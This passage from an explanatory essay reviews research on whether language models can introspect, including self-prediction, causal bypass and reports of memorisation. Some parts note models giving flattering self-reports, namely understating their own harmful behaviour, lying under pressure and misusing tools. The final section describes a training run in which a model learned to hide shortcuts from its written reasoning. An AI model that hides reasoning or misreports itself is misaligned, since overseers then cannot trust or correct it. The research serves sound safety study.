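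Signatures can also shift when the same model receives more training. Nabi compared his small model with a publicly released version trained further with reinforcement learning on school maths problems. He could still separate the two types of question perfectly, but along a different direction. The cosine similarity between the old and new directions averaged 0.45, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Model size can matter too. Chen, Plaat and van Stein copied a few features from runs with a chain of thought into runs without one. This raised the probability of the answer in a model with 2.8 billion parameters, but had no reliable effect in one with 70 million.

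Another test is to reword the question. *LogitTrace* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) used the logit lens to track the probabilities of the digits 0 to 9 through the layers just before a model gave a numerical answer. Models tended to settle on a digit in earlier layers when the question was contaminated. The researchers trained a small classifier to recognise this pattern, and it flagged the following shares of contaminated questions.

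| Model | Original wording | Reworded | In French | False alarms, original wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95.6% | 63.1% | 20.0% | 5.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 89.4% | 56.2% | 64.2% | 5.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95.7% | 63.0% | 46.4% | 12.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 87.5% | 93.1% | 78.1% | 14.8% |

Some of the drop may be correct, since a model that memorised a question in English may have to work it out in French. The labels are a bigger problem, because the contaminated questions came from older benchmarks than the clean ones, and the classifier may have learned differences in style or difficulty. An easy calculation could also settle early. The two teams also disagree about which questions are clean. Yan and colleagues treated Minerva Math as contaminated for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, while He and colleagues used it as a clean set for the same model.

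He and colleagues also tested the same questions before and after training. They took questions that their classifier almost always judged clean, trained the model on them, and applied the classifier again. The share it flagged rose from 2.2% to 45.1%, so exposure itself produces the early pattern. By then the model could complete 78.5% of the questions word for word, so the classifier missed many that the model had memorised. The test can't show that the model recalled the answers to the flagged questions, because practice on a problem could also help the model calculate the answer faster.

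## Can a model itself say whether it remembered or reasoned?

Most people can't read a model's activations, but they can ask the model whether it remembered that Jack's books have 160 pages each or worked it out. Even a correct reply might be a guess. School problems like this one are common on the internet, so "I remembered it" is a reasonable guess even for a model with no information about its own processing.

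Morris and colleagues controlled for such guesses in people by recruiting observers who saw the same choices. When the subject is a language model, a second model can be the observer. If the second model predicts or describes the first model's behaviour as well as the first model does, the comparison gives no evidence that the first has privileged access to its own workings.

### Models that predict their own replies

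Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, ran a test of this kind:

1. Give model A a large number of short tasks, such as continuing the words "Near the summits of Mount", and record its replies.
2. Turn each reply into a question about what A would do. If A wrote "Fuji", the question is what the second character of its reply would be, and the answer is "u".
3. Train A on 30,000 of these questions and answers, and train model B on the same number of questions about A.
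4. Test both models on new sets of tasks, without letting them write any steps.

| Model whose replies were predicted | Accuracy of its own predictions | Accuracy of the other model's predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |

Each model predicted its own behavior better than the other model did, so a difference in general ability can't explain the result. A shortage of examples doesn't explain it either, because GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama stopped improving after about 10,000 examples, at 35.2%.

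Binder and colleagues then trained GPT-4o on 1,000 replies from a Claude model, which also changed how GPT-4o replied to other tasks. They didn't train it on any questions about its new behaviour. Where its replies had changed, its predictions of its own replies matched the new ones 35.4% of the time and the old ones 21.7% of the time, so it wasn't only repeating facts it had learned about itself.

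Without the special training, the models predicted their own answers about as well as always guessing the most common answer would. Even with training, they failed to predict features of longer replies, such as the sentiment of a film review they would write. Llama also had no advantage over GPT-4o in predicting whether Llama would change an answer when asked "Are you sure?". Llama was right 74.5% of the time, and GPT-4o was right 76.5% of the time.

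The researchers suggest that a model predicts a property of its own reply by silently producing the reply and then working out the property. That would explain why long replies are too hard to predict. It would also limit what we can learn about memory from this ability. A model that silently arrives at 160 can report that its answer would be even, whether it recalled or calculated the number.

### A nearly identical observer

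A model might predict its own behavior better than another model does simply because the two models differ. In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) therefore compared closely similar models. Their 21 models included copies of OLMo 2 that differed only in the random numbers used to start training.

They measured each model's preference between two sentences in two ways. The direct measure compares the probabilities that the model gives to the sentences:

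ΔDirect = log P(sentence 1) − log P(sentence 2)

For the other measure, ΔMeta, they asked the model which sentence was better English and compared the probabilities of its two possible replies. If a model can consult its own knowledge of grammar, its ΔMeta should match its own ΔDirect better than it matches the ΔDirect of a closely related model.

A model's replies correlated about as closely with a near-copy's probabilities as with its own, and even the correlations with its own never exceeded 0.25. A second experiment, on which word should come next in a text, gave the same result.

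However, if two almost identical models both consulted their own states, each would also describe the other well, so neither would show an advantage. The low correlations are therefore stronger evidence against introspection here than the tie between closely related models. The result also doesn't directly contradict Binder and colleagues, because they found little self-prediction before training, and Song and colleagues did no training. Repeating Binder and colleagues' trained test with a near-copy as model B would show how much of the advantage comes from similarity.

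Researchers also disagree about what counts as introspection. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (Comşa and Shanahan, 2025) proposes a "lightweight" definition, under which a model introspects if it accurately reports an internal state and that state helped cause the report. Its example is sampling temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model picks each token. Gemini wrote a sentence and correctly inferred from it whether its temperature was high or low.

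Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, object that someone who reads their own body temperature off a thermometer would also pass. They require a process more reliable than any a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less. When they repeated the experiment with four GPT and Gemini models, the models nearly always reported a high temperature after a request for a "crazy" sentence and a low one after a request for a factual sentence, whatever the real setting was. The models judged their own temperature no better than other models did from the same text.

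This case is weaker evidence about introspection in general. None of the judgments beat chance, so any advantage would have been hard to detect. Temperature also takes effect only after the last layer has produced its output, so the network may have no internal state that corresponds to it.

### A theory of how AI assistants behave

The replies that Binder and colleagues studied were short and artificial. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked about behaviour that developers care about, including lying under pressure, misusing tools and giving up a correct answer when a user objects. They measured how often each model did these things across many situations and correlated the results with several kinds of prediction.

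| Source of the prediction | Average correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model on itself, given a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model on itself, shown the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model on "capable AI agents in general", shown the same questions | 0.28 |
| Other models on themselves, averaged, shown the same questions | 0.35 |

Averaging several models' answers removes some noise, which may explain part of the 0.35. The comparison with AI agents in general doesn't have that problem, and the models did no worse when asked about those agents instead of themselves. Recent models such as Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 were better at predicting how AI assistants behave, but not at saying what was distinctive about themselves.

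The result resembles the job-application study by Nisbett and Bellows, in which outsiders' guesses matched the reports of the people who had made the judgments. The models, too, seem to have relied on a general theory. The one consistent effect of asking a model about itself was more flattering answers. Models gave rates of harmful behaviour that were 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general.

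### The reason a model names and the one that drives its choice

Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, tested models' explanations of their choices with nearly the same design as the study of homes and films. Each model chose between two drugs, policies or pieces of software, each rated low, medium or high on four attributes (efficacy, adherence, safety and durability for drugs), and named the attribute that had mattered most. The researchers also fitted a formula with a weight for each attribute to the model's choices on other pairs, much as Morris and colleagues had done for people. If safety has a weight of 2 and option A is one level safer than B, safety adds 2 to the preference for A. The measured reason for a choice is the attribute that adds most to the preference for the option the formula predicts.

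| | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Options | Homes or films | Drugs, policies or software |
| Attributes | 9 | 4 |
| What they reported | How much each attribute had mattered over all the choices | Which attribute had mattered most in one choice |
| Agreement with the fitted weights | Average correlation of 0.57 to 0.86 | The same attribute in 61% of choices |

The results for people and models are on different scales, so they can't be compared directly. The 61% is less impressive than it looks, because often only one or two attributes favour the chosen option. If the ratings were drawn evenly, a model that picked at random among the attributes favouring its choice would match the formula roughly half the time. But the formula predicted only 80% of the models' choices, so some of the mismatches may come from errors in the formula. Mismatches were most common when two attributes had contributed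 almost equally.

When the researchers replaced a drug's durability with the symmetry of its packaging, models named packaging in only 0.3% of choices, so they weren't naming attributes arbitrarily. But when the same models rated how decisive each attribute was in a separate conversation, without being asked to choose, their top-rated attribute matched the formula just as often, 61% of the time. The models may therefore have named the attribute that seemed most important in the pair, without any record of how they had chosen. The study had no outside observer like the ones Morris and colleagues used, so it can't show whether a different model would have done equally well.

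Freedman and Toni also tested which reason had more effect when the formula and the model's explanation gave different ones. In 314 such cases, removing the attribute the formula identified changed the choice 59% of the time, while removing the one in the model's explanation changed it 36% of the time. So the stated reason often had some influence, even when it wasn't the main one.

### Training models to explain themselves

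Researchers have tried training models on explanations of what actually happens inside them, instead of on human explanations, which may have taught Claude to say that it carried the 1. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) took directions in Llama 3.1 8B's activations and trained several models to describe the kind of text that activates each direction. Another model scored the trained models' descriptions of new directions out of 100 by comparing them with reference descriptions.

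Llama 3.1 8B scored 76.2 on its own activations, compared with 70.3 for Qwen3-8B. But the older Llama 3 8B scored 77.0, and the version of Llama 3.1 8B trained as an assistant scored 77.1. Llama 3.1 70B scored 63.9, which rose to 74.1 when the researchers first trained it to translate the smaller model's activations into its own format. The advantage therefore seems to come from having similar activations, which closely related models also have. One of those models would work just as well for someone who only wants a good explanation.

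A model's explanation is more useful if it includes what would have changed the answer. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, gave Qwen3-8B multiple-choice questions with a planted hint and trained it to say how its answer would change without the hint. They took the correct explanations from the model's behaviour before this training. Training can also change the model's answers, so they added a penalty that kept those answers close to the original ones.

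Some answers changed anyway. When they did, the model's explanations usually matched its new behaviour rather than the old behaviour it had learned to describe. The explanations matched the new behaviour in 79% of these cases on the hint questions, 82% on judgments of people's conduct and 63% on decisions to refuse a request. Without the penalty, the explanations matched the old behaviour better.

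The researchers also copied activations between questions to see which ones affected the answer and which affected the explanation. Changes that shifted the answer tended to shift the explanation too, with a correlation of 0.89 in the model trained with the penalty and 0.53 in the model trained without it. This suggests that the model trained with the penalty uses much of the same computation to produce its answer and to explain it.

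The same method could train a model to predict whether it would give the same answer without written steps, because making it answer without them provides the correct label for training. The prediction would show whether the model needed the written steps, but not whether it recalled the answer or computed it without writing anything out.

### A correct report with the wrong cause

A model can be trained to report its internal state accurately without the report depending on that state. Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026) call this "causal bypass" in *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*. Suppose a developer trains a model to say "I remembered it" after answers it retrieved. The model might learn that famous problems are usually retrieved and base its report on how famous the problem seems. The report would often be right, but it would stay the same if someone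 erased the model's memory of the answer.

Tang and colleagues tested for this with states they could measure exactly, such as how strongly one neuron responded to a particular word. They trained Llama 3.2 1B to report the value, then tested it while the neuron responded normally. They also replaced the neuron's value with a random one and checked whether the report matched the new value.

After ordinary training, the model's reports of normal neuron values were accurate. When those values were replaced, its reports for neurons in late layers mostly did not follow the new values, apparently because the model had learned to predict the neuron's value from other information. For some neurons in early layers, the correlation between the reports and the replaced values was as high as 0.86.

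The researchers then replaced values during training too and rewarded the model for reporting the replacement. This removed most of the bypass without making reports of normal values less accurate. It also helped with unfamiliar kinds of text, but not with neurons or layers that the training hadn't covered.

A report that follows a replaced value isn't enough either, because the model might notice only that something is wrong. Tang and colleagues therefore require success on both tests. That standard is hard to meet for a report of recall, because nobody can yet locate and replace a memory as precisely as they can a neuron's value.

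### What models report without such training

In the concept injection experiments, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 sometimes noticed a concept that researchers had added to their activations. Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, looked for a similar ability in eight smaller models, with 0.5 to 15 billion parameters, and used stricter controls:

- Sham trials, with the same questions but no alteration, catch a model that always says something has changed.
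- Random alterations that disrupt the model about as much catch one that notices only general damage.
- An observer that sees only the text shows how much a reader could infer without any access to the activations.

The models' reports failed even the first control, telling real alterations from sham ones no better than chance (AUC 0.5007). Ferrara could properly match the disruption in only one model, but this matters little because the other controls could only have lowered the score.

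Information about the alteration was available inside the models. Probes on two of them detected it with accuracies of 75.0% and 95.8%, and a model trained to report such alterations got all 200 test trials right. One untrained model, Qwen2.5-7B, always gave the same yes-or-no answer but was less confident when Ferrara had altered its activations, with an AUC of 0.647. So a network can contain the information needed to answer a question about its own processing and not use it in its reply. The eight models are much smaller than the Claude models, which may explain why they did worse.

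### Asking about memory

Researchers seem to have rarely asked a model directly whether it remembered an answer and then compared its reply with what it is known to have seen. The closest experiments address slightly different questions.

*The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) asked models which of two names they recognised better. A model's answers correlated at about 0.6 with how widely other models knew the names, but among names it knew, they had almost no relation to its own measured knowledge. The models almost always chose a name they knew over an invented one. A model asked whether it remembers Jack's problem might likewise answer based on whether the problem is well known.

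Models can also deny knowing something they have probably stored. *Knowing Without Naming* (Xia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave six models definitions and asked for the words. Given the definition of "unilateralism", Qwen2.5-72B answered "isolationism" in all 21 attempts. It could pick the right word from four options, and it produced the word in all 20 attempts when told that it began with "u". But when the researchers rejected its answer and gave it the option of saying that the word was on the tip of its tongue, it said it didn't know the word.

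Over the whole set, such reports didn't distinguish the words that models could recognise from those they couldn't. The models may have worked out some of the missing words from the definition and the first letter, so getting a word right with a hint doesn't always prove that it was in memory.

Two other studies controlled what the model had seen. Suslov (2026), in *Predicting Training Exposure and Response Reliability in a Small Language Model*, trained a small model on invented biographies and added a separate network to predict whether the model had seen the information a question asked for. The network's success was limited, especially when the model had seen only part of the information. *Do Large Language Models Know How Much They Know?* (2025) trained models on invented diaries and asked them to recall every entry by one person. With enough scale, the models recalled the right number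 of entries, so they can use information about how much they remember. Neither study asked a model where its answer had come from.

A direct test could combine methods that researchers already use:

1. Pick questions at random and train the model on them, so that the questions it has seen are no more famous or easier than the rest.
2. Give some of them a false answer, such as 175 for Jack's books. If the model later replies 175 without writing any steps, it almost certainly retrieved it, because no sensible calculation gives that number.
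3. For comparison, collect answers that it can't have retrieved, such as 270 for the altered twin, also without written steps.
4. After each answer, ask whether the model remembered it or worked it out.
5. Show the same questions and answers to a copy of the model from before the training, and ask it to guess which answers the trained model remembered.
6. Weaken the memory, for example by undoing part of the training. If the answer changes from 175 to 160, the report should change too.

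The observer is necessary because 175 is wrong, and anyone who notices the error might guess that the model had learned the answer somewhere. Using problems that are hard to check would weaken this clue, as would having the model memorise some correct answers too.

The score has to include false alarms. If a model says "I remembered it" after 80% of retrieved answers and 75% of calculated ones, its reports barely help distinguish the two. As in Ferrara's study, a probe should also check whether the network contains information about how it got the answer. If it doesn't, training the model to report honestly wouldn't help.

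### When training changes only the report

Developers could also try to train models not to invent steps for answers they remembered, but this might only teach them to hide the invention better. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026), Google describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The model openly discussed shortcuts 61% less often, but the share of its shortcuts that it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google gives this as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

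The same could happen with reports of memory. If a developer penalised a model for writing "I remember this one", the phrase would probably become rarer, but the model might still retrieve answers and write steps for them. Rewarding the phrase could make it more common after calculated answers too. To avoid both problems, the developer would need to check each report against separate evidence of where the answer came from, such as the planted false answers.
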